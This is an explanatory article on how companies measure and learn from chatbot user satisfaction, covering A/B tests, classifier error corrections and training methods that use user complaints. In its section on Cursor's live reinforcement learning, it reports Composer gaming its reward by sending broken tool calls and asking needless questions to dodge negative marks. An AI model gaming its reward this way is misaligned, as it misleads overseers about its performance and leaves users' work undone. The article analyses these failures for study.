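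The cost to users depends on how large a fault the company chooses. To compare the share of satisfied users in two equal groups, a common approximation for the number needed in each is:

users per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the usual share of satisfied users and d is the fall to be detected. This gives the test about an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. If 80% of users are normally satisfied:

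| Fall in satisfaction | Users per group | Extra dissatisfied users |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6,400 | 128 |
| 5 points | 1,024 | 51 |
| 10 points | 256 | 26 |

A test with a large fault needs far fewer users, so it makes fewer people unhappy in total. But each user runs a greater risk, and the company learns only that its measure can detect large faults.

These numbers also leave out how badly each person is affected. A bad answer about song lyrics wastes a minute, while one about a drug dose could injure someone. Most users don't know they are in an experiment. The harm can also outlast the test. In the 47-day search experiment, the worst-affected users eventually made up to 20% fewer daily visits. A company that runs such a test should at least exclude medical, legal and financial questions, keep the test short and decide in advance when to stop.

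A company can test a measure in gentler ways than deliberately making its product worse. It can withhold an improvement from a random group for a few weeks, so that nobody gets a worse product than before. Cursor's comparison of agents with and without semantic search took this form. It can also recruit paid volunteers who know that some answers may be bad, or check its measures against changes that experts have already judged, as Yandex did. Studying the effects of accidental faults on users does them no further harm, but such faults seldom affect a random group, so other differences between the affected users and everyone else may distort the result.

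### Comparing the measure with later outcomes

Return visits are easy to record but hard to interpret, because people may come back out of habit, because their employer pays for only one tool, or because yesterday's answer didn't work. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* found that very high use was correlated with self-reported signs of dependence, both in data from the platform and in a 28-day experiment with almost 1,000 people. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the dependence or that these users were dissatisfied, but a company that treated frequent return as proof of satisfaction would count them among its most satisfied users.

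Randomly assigning users to two versions of a product solves part of this problem. Habit brings people back to both versions, so a difference in retention between the groups must have another cause. But if users have no alternative to the product, retention will barely fall even when one version is much worse. Testing on new users may be more sensitive because their habits are weaker. Retention is also measured per person, so when someone gets fifty answers in a week and then returns, we can't tell from the log which answers were good.

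A company can judge individual answers more closely by checking whether people kept the work. Editing software can record how much of the generated code or text remains a day or a week later. This would catch a user who thanks the chatbot and then deletes everything it wrote. But people also keep code they haven't read, delete good code when plans change, and completely rewrite drafts that helped them work out what they wanted to say.

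Whether code runs is a more objective measure, but a program can run without errors and still add up the wrong column. Automated tests check only what somebody thought to test. Even a failure can be what the user wanted, for example if they asked for a test that reproduces a known bug.

Outcomes like these measure task success rather than satisfaction, so they shouldn't always match the satisfaction measure. If users praise code that later fails, the company learns from the mismatch that some satisfied users got bad answers, which a survey would have missed.

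### Correcting a count for the detector's errors

A company that knows how often its detector is wrong can correct its totals. Let the flagged share be the proportion of messages that the detector marks as feedback, and the true share the proportion that actually contain it. The correctly flagged messages can be counted in two ways, and both must give the same number:

flagged share × precision = true share × recall

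Dividing both sides by recall gives:

true share = flagged share × precision / recall

Liu and colleagues measured a precision of 61% and a recall of 36% for GPT-4o-mini. At those rates, if the model flagged 10% of the messages in a log as feedback, about 17% of all messages in the log would actually contain feedback (10% × 0.61 / 0.36).

A small test makes the result uncertain. If the recall of 36% came from 100 messages with feedback, its margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, and the true share could be from 13% to 23% even if the precision figure were exact.

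A bigger problem is that precision changes when the model improves. Suppose the 17% is correct. In 1,000 messages, the detector flags 61 of the 169 that contain feedback and 39 of the 831 that don't, a false-alarm rate of 4.7%. Then a better model reduces the messages with feedback to 80. At the same rates, the detector flags 29 of them and 43 of the other 920, or 7.2% of all messages. Precision has fallen to 40%, but the old correction still uses 61%, so it gives 12.2% instead of the true 8%, and the company would miss almost half of the improvement.

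A formula based on the false-alarm rate avoids this particular error:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the improved model, the second formula gives (7.2% − 4.7%) / (36% − 4.7%), or 8%. But it still assumes that the detector finds the same fraction of real feedback as before. If users complain more politely and recall drops to 25%, the detector will flag about 8.1% of messages while the true share remains 17%. The formula would then give about 11%, and the company would wrongly report an improvement.

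Changes in the model can have the same effect. Once it stops making crude mistakes, users may stop saying "that's wrong" and instead ask long questions about details, which a detector could miss. The company therefore needs to label a new random sample by hand whenever its users, its model or its detector changes. It should also label a separate sample for each group it wants to compare, since a detector may miss more complaints in one language than in another.

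Even a perfect correction fixes only the total. It doesn't show which messages were mislabeled, so a team that trains a model on those labels will still include all the mistakes.

### OpenAI's good and bad interactions

OpenAI has applied a satisfaction classifier to a very large log. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes use of the consumer product up to July 2025. The study covers 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

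The classifier uses signs in a user's next message to judge whether the previous answer was good or bad. David Deming, one of the researchers, explains in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane* (2025) that GPT-5 labelled single messages and could use the ten messages before each one as context. The team chose this compromise because some people keep one long conversation that jumps between subjects, but a single message often contains too little information on its own.

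The team checked its labels against human judgement on messages from WildChat, but the check was weak for satisfaction. According to Thoughtful Technologist's newsletter *How People Use ChatGPT*, the check used 149 conversations, and the human annotators' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.13 on interaction quality, compared with 0.46 on conversation topic. If two annotators each called 80% of interactions good, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and a score of 0.13 would mean they agreed about 72% of the time. The classifier may still be good, but annotators who disagree this much can't provide a standard to test it against.

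Chatterji and colleagues also compared the classifier with direct user feedback, the kind ChatGPT collects through its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In a passage quoted by National Review, they report that "Asking" messages, which seek information or advice, got better ratings than others from both the classifier and the users. This agreement is reassuring, but it is between ratings for a whole category of messages. A classifier that labelled half of all messages at random would still tend to rate the same category higher, but by a smaller margin. Comparing the two ratings for each answer that users rated would be a stricter test, though it would cover only users who press the buttons. Both signals could favour answers that flatter people.

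According to a blog post also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, the researchers protected users' privacy by looking only at the classifier's output and never at the conversations. They therefore couldn't make the usual correction, which is to have people label a random sample of the ChatGPT messages and use it to estimate the classifier's errors. They used WildChat as a substitute, but it had different users and mostly older models.

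eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that by mid-2025 positive follow-ups were more than four times as common as negative ones, and that the gap had been growing. The ratio was 7 to 1 for self-expression but only about 2 to 1 for multimedia and technical help. In WildFeedback, by contrast, signs of dissatisfaction were more than twice as common as signs of satisfaction. The models and users were different, but the two classifiers probably also used different criteria for a positive message, so the size of such a ratio means little outside its own study.

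Even a small error rate can distort the ratio. Suppose that 90 of 100 follow-ups are positive and 10 are negative, and the classifier mislabels one in ten of each. It will count 82 as positive and 18 as negative, which turns a ratio of 9 to 1 into less than 5 to 1.

A rise in the ratio is better evidence than its level, if the classifier and its errors stay the same. It can show that praise is growing relative to complaint among people who write back, but not why. One possible cause is a change in what people ask. Deming reports that technical help fell from nearly 12% of messages to about 5% in a year. If the ratio for technical help stayed at 2 to 1 and the ratio for every other topic at 4 to 1, and users reacted equally often to all topics, this shift alone would raise the overall ratio only from 3.6 to 3.8. The growth of multimedia, which also has a low ratio, would lower it. Changes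 in the mix of topics therefore probably don't explain a large rise, but people may also be asking easier questions within each topic.

Ratios can also mislead when their two counts change at different rates. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a test in which MSN moved a group of links higher on its home page. The share of views that led to a click fell by 40%, which looked like a failure, but clicks had risen by 74% and views by 200%. They recommend always reporting both counts next to the ratio.

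A chatbot company could count positive and negative follow-ups separately per 1,000 answers. Suppose positive follow-ups stay at 80 while negative ones fall from 40 to 20, so the ratio doubles from 2 to 4. The separate counts show that the whole change comes from fewer complaints. The model may have made fewer mistakes, or half of the people who used to complain may now leave without saying anything. The log would look the same in both cases, so the company would have to ask some of the people who left.

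## Can a model learn from conversations that went badly?

Some users leave without saying why, but others stay to complain, and the company has their messages. A user who writes "the date is wrong" has identified a failure and part of the fix. Researchers have tried to train models on such messages, with mixed results.

### Praise, complaints and rewritten answers

Liu and colleagues tested the simplest method on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. Their detector sorted follow-up messages from LMSYS and WildChat into praise, complaints and neither. They then used KTO, a training method that needs only a good or bad mark for each answer, to make praised answers more likely and criticised answers less likely. The training didn't use the content of complaints, so "make it shorter" and "the date is wrong" each counted as one bad mark.

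GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part questions written by people, and on 500 requests from WildBench, which are longer and harder and come from real users. With LMSYS data, Vicuna's WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3, while its MT-Bench score stayed at 6.09. With WildChat data, its WildBench score fell less, to 24.3. Mistral's WildBench score started much lower, at −19.0. It hardly changed with LMSYS data but rose to 11.7 with WildChat data.

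Liu and colleagues give no error margins for these runs. In their other experiments, WildBench scores usually varied by one to three points between runs, so the fall to 24.3 could be chance, but the fall to 21.3 probably isn't. Users in LMSYS often praised a model for going along with a jailbreak, so the praised answers may have been poor examples. The detector's many errors could also explain the fall.

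The researchers then tried to use what the complaints said. GPT-4o-mini received the request, the criticised answer and the complaint, and wrote a new answer. The small model learned to give this new answer to the original request. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini also wrote answers from scratch, without seeing the complaint, for both criticised and randomly chosen conversations. The table shows average scores over five training runs, with the margins that Liu and colleagues report:

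| Test, model and data | Random conversations, from scratch | Criticised, from scratch | Criticised, rewritten using the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.37 ± 0.06 | 6.53 ± 0.09 | 6.68 ± 0.03 |
| MT-Bench, Vicuna, WildChat | 6.19 ± 0.02 | 6.38 ± 0.07 | 6.86 ± 0.02 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral, LMSYS | 6.02 ± 0.03 | 5.87 ± 0.07 | 5.86 ± 0.02 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral, WildChat | 5.96 ± 0.44 | 5.77 ± 0.04 | 6.32 ± 0.03 |
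| WildBench, Vicuna, LMSYS | 28.9 ± 3.4 | 28.7 ± 1.9 | 24.5 ± 1.3 |
| WildBench, Vicuna, WildChat | 28.7 ± 1.2 | 28.0 ± 1.4 | 23.4 ± 1.9 |
| WildBench, Mistral, LMSYS | 49.0 ± 3.4 | 49.0 ± 1.7 | 41.5 ± 1.3 |
| WildBench, Mistral, WildChat | 56.2 ± 1.3 | 51.7 ± 1.3 | 31.8 ± 0.6 |

On MT-Bench, models trained on rewrites that used the complaint scored higher than models trained on random conversations in three of the four comparisons. The gain for Mistral with WildChat data, one of the three, is smaller than the margin of 0.44 on the random runs. It is still statistically significant by the paper's test, so the margin may be a misprint.

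On WildBench, models trained on the rewrites scored lowest every time, 4 to 24 points below those trained on random conversations. Training on answers written from scratch worked about equally well whether the conversations were criticised or random, with gaps well within the error margins. The exception was Mistral with WildChat data, which did clearly better with random conversations. Most of Mistral's improvement therefore came from copying GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, rather than from users' complaints.

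To help explain why the rewrites did badly, Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare GPT-4o-mini's rewrite with the answer it wrote from scratch. With the complaint included in its input, the reward model favored the rewrite about half the time (48% for LMSYS and 44% for WildChat). Those figures fell to 19% and 9% when the input was only the original request. The rewrites evidently met wishes that were not in the request. A model trained on them learns to add things nobody has asked for, which would hurt most on a test with detailed instructions, such as WildBench.

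Judging by the reward model's scores, the answers users complained about also weren't especially bad compared with others. GPT-4o-mini's answer from scratch scored higher than the original in 86% of the LMSYS conversations where users complained and 88% of the random ones.

### Criticised answers as negative examples

In *DRIFT*, Wang and colleagues did without a stronger model, pairing each criticised answer with a new one from the model under training. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

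loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))])

Here π is the probability the model gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability a frozen reference copy gives the same answer. The first logarithm inside the brackets measures how much more probable the chosen answer has become, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. σ turns the difference between the two into a number between 0 and 1, and β, which was 0.1 here, controls how much a given difference counts.

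At the start, the model and the copy are identical, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer becomes 100 times as probable and the rejected one 100 times less probable, the bracket is 9.2 and the loss falls to about 0.34. The probability of a long answer is the product of hundreds of token probabilities, so small changes in each can produce factors this large. The loss depends only on the difference, so it would fall just as far if the chosen answer's probability stayed the same and the rejected one became 10,000 times less probable.

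Training began with 491 pairs from conversations where a criticised answer led to a satisfactory one. The model then wrote new answers and was trained on the resulting pairs, and the updated model repeated the process. Wang and colleagues compared this method with two existing ones, adapted to the same data. The table shows WildBench scores for a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters, after two rounds with about 4,000 examples. These scores aren't comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, who used a different scoring prompt.

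| Method | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 48.7 |
| DRIFT | Model's new answer | Logged answer with a DSAT label | 51.1 |
| IterDPO | Model's new answer, written with the complaint | Model's new answer, written without it | 48.9 |
| SPIN | Logged answer with a SAT label | Model's new answer | 37.9 |

DRIFT reached 51.7 with all of the roughly 11,000 criticised answers. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, another test of general requests, rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. With a correction for answer length, it rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%, so much of the uncorrected gain may come from longer answers, which automated judges tend to favour.

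SPIN may have collapsed because SAT labels are unreliable, as WildFeedback's own test had suggested, or because it trained a newer model to prefer older models' answers to its own. The logged answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scores only 30.0 on the test where SPIN collapsed.

The evidence favours the second explanation. SPIN fell even further, to 25.9, on UltraFeedback, a dataset where GPT-4 had scored answers from several models and no user had given a SAT label. Its answers also became a third shorter on WildFeedback, closer to the length of GPT-3.5's. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained another recent model, Qwen3-4B, to reproduce WildFeedback's logged answers, and its AlpacaEval win rate dropped from 37.9% to 18.9%. Those answers included criticised ones, so that experiment doesn't isolate the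 effect of the SAT labels either.

Wang and colleagues suggest that SPIN's fixed set of answers grew "stale". They also show mathematically that its training signal can shrink once the model resembles those answers. That could explain why a model stops improving, but not why SPIN lost six points in its first round. Unreliable SAT labels may have made the loss worse, though nobody has measured by how much. Measuring this would require newer models to rewrite the praised answers, so that only the labels differed in quality.

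The age of the answers may also explain part of DRIFT's success. A model that learns to avoid answers from GPT-3.5 could improve even if the complaints carried no information. DRIFT raised the score to 50.3 on UltraFeedback, without any user complaints. It also reached 51.0 on WildFeedback when the model wrote its new answers without seeing the complaint, so the wording of the complaints added little. Wang and colleagues argue instead that real dissatisfaction provides informative negative examples. Researchers could test this by rejecting randomly chosen logged answers instead. If the score rose as much, the DSAT labels would have contributed nothing.

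### Rescoring an answer after the user replies

A single mark for a whole answer is crude, because most of the answer may be fine. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead look at each token, a word or part of a word. The model first calculates how probable each token of the answer was, given the conversation so far. It then repeats the calculation with the user's next message added to the prompt, along with an instruction to use this "future user message" as guidance. The signal for each token is a log-ratio:

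A_i = log[π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens)]

Here x is the conversation up to the request, y_i is the i-th token of the answer, and o is the user's reply. Training makes tokens with a positive A_i more probable and tokens with a negative A_i less probable. This is called self-distillation because the same model does both calculations, and it learns to answer as it would have with hindsight.

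In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants the answer YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user writes, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose, with invented numbers, that the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.6 before the complaint and 0.03 after it, which gives a log-ratio of log(0.03 / 0.6), or about −3. If the probability of "YES" itself goes from 0.90 to 0.95, its log-ratio is about +0.05. The model therefore learns to stop after "YES", but not to avoid "YES" itself.

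This method needs no SAT or DSAT label because the direction and size of each correction come from how the model's word probabilities change when it sees the user's next message. If a user asks for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Just" become much less probable, while the probabilities of the other words hardly change. If the user asks for 27 × 4 after getting an email, the new message is irrelevant to the email, so nearly all the log-ratios are close to zero.

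Kleine Buening and colleagues sometimes found weakly positive values, rather than zero, after a change of subject, especially on tokens the model had been unsure about. They infer that the model treats a new subject as neutral or mildly positive evidence about the last answer. This makes sense if people usually move on once they have what they need. But someone might also give up on a tax question and ask for a recipe, and training may then slightly reinforce the failed answer.

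The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 exchanges from WildFeedback and on the same number from a random sample of WildChat:

| Test | Before training | WildFeedback | Random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
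| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The random sample did little harm, which is encouraging for a method that uses raw logs. But it brought only about half the gain on the first two tests and almost none on the others. The larger gains came from data that Shi and colleagues had selected with the help of SAT and DSAT labels, so labels still helped indirectly. The differences are also small, and the main tables give no error margins.

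The method depends on a model that can make good use of a complaint. Two versions of Olmo 3, another open model, improved only slightly. Qwen3-4B gained eight points on AlpacaEval but lost about one on maths and coding. Older models would probably use complaints less well. In the LMSYS conversations that Liu and colleagues studied, the reward model scored the chatbot's second attempt higher than its first only 58% of the time, even with the complaint in view.

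The method also does not separate reasonable wishes from harmful ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour through repeated replies.

### When a complaint contains a new wish

The request for a more formal email raises the same problem as Liu and colleagues' rewrites. Perhaps the first draft should have been formal, or the user changed their mind. If the model learns to write all work emails formally, it will disappoint users who want a friendly one.

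Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* by splitting each user reply into parts and comparing each part with the original request. A "Fix" is something every good answer needed, such as a correct fact. A "Spec" is a preference that only some good answers would meet, such as an analogy with a kitchen. Anything that gives no reliable direction for improvement, such as an unrelated request for a poem, is "Null".

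Only Fixes change the model's default behaviour, through a version of self-distillation. A second component, trained separately on Specs, reads each request and draft answer and either leaves the draft alone or suggests a change. Null parts produce no positive update, so a change of subject would no longer count as mild approval.

Li and colleagues report strong results on two collections of user feedback, one of them simulated. But the system relies on the model's judgement of what the request required. A labelled y-axis could be a Fix if every good chart needs one, or a Spec if the user only wanted it for a presentation. If the model mistakes a Spec for a Fix, it can still learn to do by default what one user wanted once.

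Self-distillation may also work better when combined with a simple score for each answer. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a personal assistant on replies from simulated users with fixed preferences, such as a teacher who wanted friendly comments. A judge model scored each answer as good, bad or neutral and turned any correction in the user's reply into a hint. The assistant took about 30 sessions on average to satisfy the users' preferences when trained on hints alone, 14 on scores alone and 10 on both. Many replies contained no usable hint, but every judged reply received a score. The judge counted a repeated request as dissatisfaction, which was safe only because the simulated users asked for revisions when an answer didn't meet their preferences.

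### How much did Meta's model learn from its users?

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, by a team at Meta, filtered out bad rewrites, unlike *DRIFT* and Liu and colleagues' experiments. The team used GPT-4o to find WildChat messages in which users tried again and gave some feedback, which made up 26.5% of all user messages. Llama 3.1 8B then revised its own answer using each message. The original and the revision became a preference pair, together with a summary of the user's tastes from earlier conversations. The team discarded revisions that an existing reward model scored lower than the original, and used further filters to remove poor-quality pairs.

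The team also tried a method for requests that had received no feedback. The model wrote 64 answers to each request, the reward model ranked them using the user's summary, and training favoured the best answer over the worst.

The table compares these methods with versions that used less information about the user. For the first column, OpenAI's o3 judged whether the user would prefer each model's answers or ChatGPT's original ones. The second column shows AlpacaEval win rates, corrected for length.

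| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| New answers from scratch | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Revisions based on the user's message | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without the user's history | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with the user's history | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Using the user's message raised the score by almost six points on the first test, which rewards answers that suit a particular person. It made hardly any difference on AlpacaEval, which has no particular user. The large gain on AlpacaEval came from the reward model, whether or not the user's history was included. This partly reconciles Meta's results with those of Liu and colleagues, since a complaint seems to be more useful for learning one person's tastes than for answering strangers.

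The filters mattered even more. With them, revisions based on users' messages brought gains of 23.4 points on the user-based test and 17.7 on standard ones. Without them, the gains were only 2.5 and 3.3 points. Most of the benefit therefore depended on a judgement of quality that did not come from the users. Ten people who compared answers preferred the model trained with the filters to the original in 72.6% of cases.

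Meta's team also reports better reasoning, with average accuracy on four benchmarks rising from 26.5% to 31.8%. But the complaints in this experiment came from simulated users who pointed out the mistaken step in a mathematical solution. Human annotators had already identified those steps, so the complaints were much more reliable than those of ordinary users.

### Failures that nobody complained about

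Polarity training, DRIFT and self-distillation all need the user to reply to the model's answer. DRIFT used only conversations with a DSAT label. Kleine Buening and colleagues had to drop about 6,000 of WildFeedback's 20,000 conversations because they contained no such reply. These methods also can't use the last answer in any conversation, since the user didn't respond to it. If users say nothing about most failures, as the WildChat estimates suggest, these methods miss most of them.

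Some lessons from complaints will still help silent users. A model that learns from one person's complaint to obey word limits will also obey them for someone who would never have complained. But users don't complain about a false date they haven't noticed, and if they thank the model for the answer, polarity training will reinforce the error.

Meta's method of ranking new answers can use requests without a reply, but it doesn't show whether the original answer failed. The team also kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback, so people who never comment had little influence on the result.

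Another approach is to train a reward model on the replies users send, then use it to score any answer, including one that drew no reply. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 186,000 labelled replies from WildChat. Llama 3.1 8B's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 when the reward model ranked fresh answers throughout training, but only to 58.6 when Llama wrote all its answers before training began.

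But the labels again depend on interpretation. Peng and colleagues treat relevant follow-up questions as "positive engagement", while Meta's team gives "Could you provide more details?" as an example of dissatisfaction.

A few wrong labels can also have a large effect. Peng and colleagues found 572 cases, about 0.3% of the data, where users had complained about a justified refusal. Correcting these cases raised the share of tests in which the reward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. It also lowered the model's accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal from 97.0% to 72.0%.

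Polite users cause the opposite error. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models work for simulated users by day and train each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. One judge was a separate model that was given only the user's request and reaction. In a test on other conversations, it had misclassified fewer than 3% of negative reactions as positive. Yet on a simulated shopping site, it classified polite remarks as approval even when users were giving up, and three of five models collapsed after the first night's training.

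A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five models performed nearly as well as those trained on the true outcomes, but they then declined because so few reactions were clear enough to use. Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failures among the training examples correlated at −0.81 with the final result.

In another test, the simulated customers could not see whether the model had completed their task. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures that a customer had thanked the model for. A judge that was better at reading messages could not have solved this, because the customers didn't know anything had gone wrong.

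## What happens in products that train on live user behaviour?

Most research on learning from complaints uses old logs. In a live product, the model learns from users' reactions and then produces the answers they react to next, so a mistake in the reward can grow with every new version. Cursor has described how this happened to Composer, the AI agent in its code editor.

### A new version every five hours

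Companies usually train coding agents in simulated environments. It is fairly easy to simulate a computer but hard to simulate the person giving the instructions, so Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain why Cursor also trains on real users. (RL is reinforcement learning.) The process has five steps:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version of Composer, collecting billions of tokens.
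2. It converts these responses into rewards.
3. The training program adjusts the model to earn higher rewards.
4. The team runs the new version on internal tests to check that it hasn't become much worse at anything.
5. If it passes, Cursor releases it to people who use "Auto", the setting in which Cursor picks the model for them.

The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version in training. With older data, the team would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the rewards are noisy and the team needs large batches to make progress.

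In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Composer also responded 10.3% faster, which may have prevented some complaints. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates or error margins. If the changes are relative and 100 of every 1,000 requests previously led to a dissatisfied follow-up, about 97 would now. Cursor gained roughly as much by letting its agent search code by meaning. An improvement of this size is useful across a large product but too small for one person to notice.

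Live training is only part of how Cursor improves its agent. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2.

### Two ways to avoid a bad mark

Composer does much of its work through tool calls, which are instructions to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to send invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not receive a negative reward.

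The model learned to make broken calls even though its developers had thrown those examples away. This probably happened because training made ordinary failed attempts less likely. The probabilities of everything the model might do must add up to one, so the broken calls, which training never discouraged, became more likely. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

The second problem involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a question whenever an edit was risky. Ambiguous requests sometimes call for a question, but a good reward must at some point favour doing the work. Cursor's reward never did, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply until the team changed the reward.

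An invented example shows how both habits can improve a company's figures. Of 1,000 requests, the agent completes 90% of the 800 easy ones and 20% of the 200 hard ones. Users complain about half of the failed edits and nothing else.

| What the agent does | Requests completed | Attempts that count | Measured success | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts every request | 760 | 1,000 | 76% | 120 |
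| Sends broken tool calls on half of the hard requests | 740 | 900 | 82% | 80 |
| Asks a question on every hard request | 720 | 800 | 90% | 40 |

In the last row, complaints have fallen by two thirds and measured success has risen by 14 points, although the agent completes fewer requests. The hard requests are no easier, but they no longer produce evidence of failure. The example may understate the value of questions, because it ends before the user can answer them, and a good question may lead to a better edit. But it shows why a company can't judge its agent by complaints and surviving edits alone. The company also needs to know how many requests led to an edit, and Jackson and colleagues don't report that figure for their A/B test.

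### Do real users expose the tricks?

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating by a model is more likely in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so each instance of cheating becomes "a bug report" that the team can use. The researchers add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

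The difficulty lies in that condition, which did not hold in either of Cursor's own examples. Jackson and colleagues do not credit users with finding either problem, and they caught the excessive questions through monitoring. A user who patiently answers a needless question leaves much the same log as one who was glad to be asked.

The argument is strongest for code that visibly fails, and people seem more willing to object in software development than elsewhere. It is weaker for code that runs but gives wrong results, such as incorrectly rounded invoices. If nobody notices the error, the edit stays in the code and no complaint follows, so the edit counts as a success on both of Cursor's measures. A frustrated user might also turn off Auto and choose another company's model, and would then disappear from the data.

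Even professional developers rarely say clearly whether they are satisfied. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team analysed 125,528 working sessions between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. A language model labelled each reply as positive, negative or neutral, favouring neutral in unclear cases. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The Qwen team thinks engineers usually go straight to their next request when the assistant has done well. Its labelling instructions therefore count an immediate new request as a sign of approval, although people also move on when they haven't yet noticed a bug.

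User feedback may change as agents take on longer jobs. Composer's users currently respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. However, each judgment will also cover hours of work, and a user who returns to several thousand lines of new code will probably check a smaller share of it.

### Why discarding failures is a poor remedy

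A developer might respond by training only on work that nobody criticised. The Qwen team tried several versions of this idea, training a model to imitate the logged sessions and varying the weight given to the criticised parts. The scores are averages over three versions of SWE-bench, in which a model must fix problems in real software and pass automated tests.

| Weight on criticised work | Average score |
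|---|---|
| 0 (discarded) | 37.2% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 1 (same as other work) | 41.8% |

Discarding the criticised stretches made the model worse, apparently because they still contained a lot of useful code. Leaving out entire failed or abandoned sessions did not significantly improve it either. The scores fluctuate, so the advantage of 0.8 may be partly luck.

The team did better with a version of KTO, the method that Liu and colleagues had used on whole answers. The team applied it separately to each praised or criticised stretch of work between two user messages, and trained the model to imitate the neutral stretches as before. The score rose from 54.2% with plain imitation to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal benchmark.

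These scores come from benchmark tests, so the model couldn't have raised them just by discouraging complaints. An automated judge also found that when the model failed a task, it made fewer pointless retries and explained more clearly what had gone wrong, which is the opposite of sending a broken tool call. But the Qwen team used stored sessions, so its model had no chance to exploit a flaw in the labels over many rounds of release and retraining, as Composer did.

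### What an accepted suggestion measures

Before Composer, Cursor used live training for Tab, an autocomplete model that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or ignores it by typing on. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

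0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only if p is above 25%. (Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and other factors.) Composer's reward was also zero for doing nothing, which had bad results. A zero reward makes more sense for autocomplete, because a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing, while someone who has asked an agent for a change still needs it.

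The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. GitHub reports similar changes for three releases of its own edit-prediction model. The last column multiplies the two changes to estimate the number of accepted suggestions:

| Model | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
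| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The acceptance rate rose every time, but only GitHub's April release led to many more accepted suggestions. The main benefit of the others was fewer interruptions. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites a study in which programmers rejected about 70% of the suggestions from GitHub's Copilot. If Tab started from the same rate, programmers would have rejected 700 of every 1,000 old suggestions and about 487 of the 790 new ones that replaced them. Having 30% fewer useless suggestions to read is a real improvement, but the number of accepted suggestions would have barely changed, from 300 to about 303.

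An accepted suggestion can also waste time. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, work out how likely acceptance must be before a suggestion saves time on average:

minimum chance = (checking time + waiting time) / (time to write the code after a rejection − time to correct an accepted suggestion)

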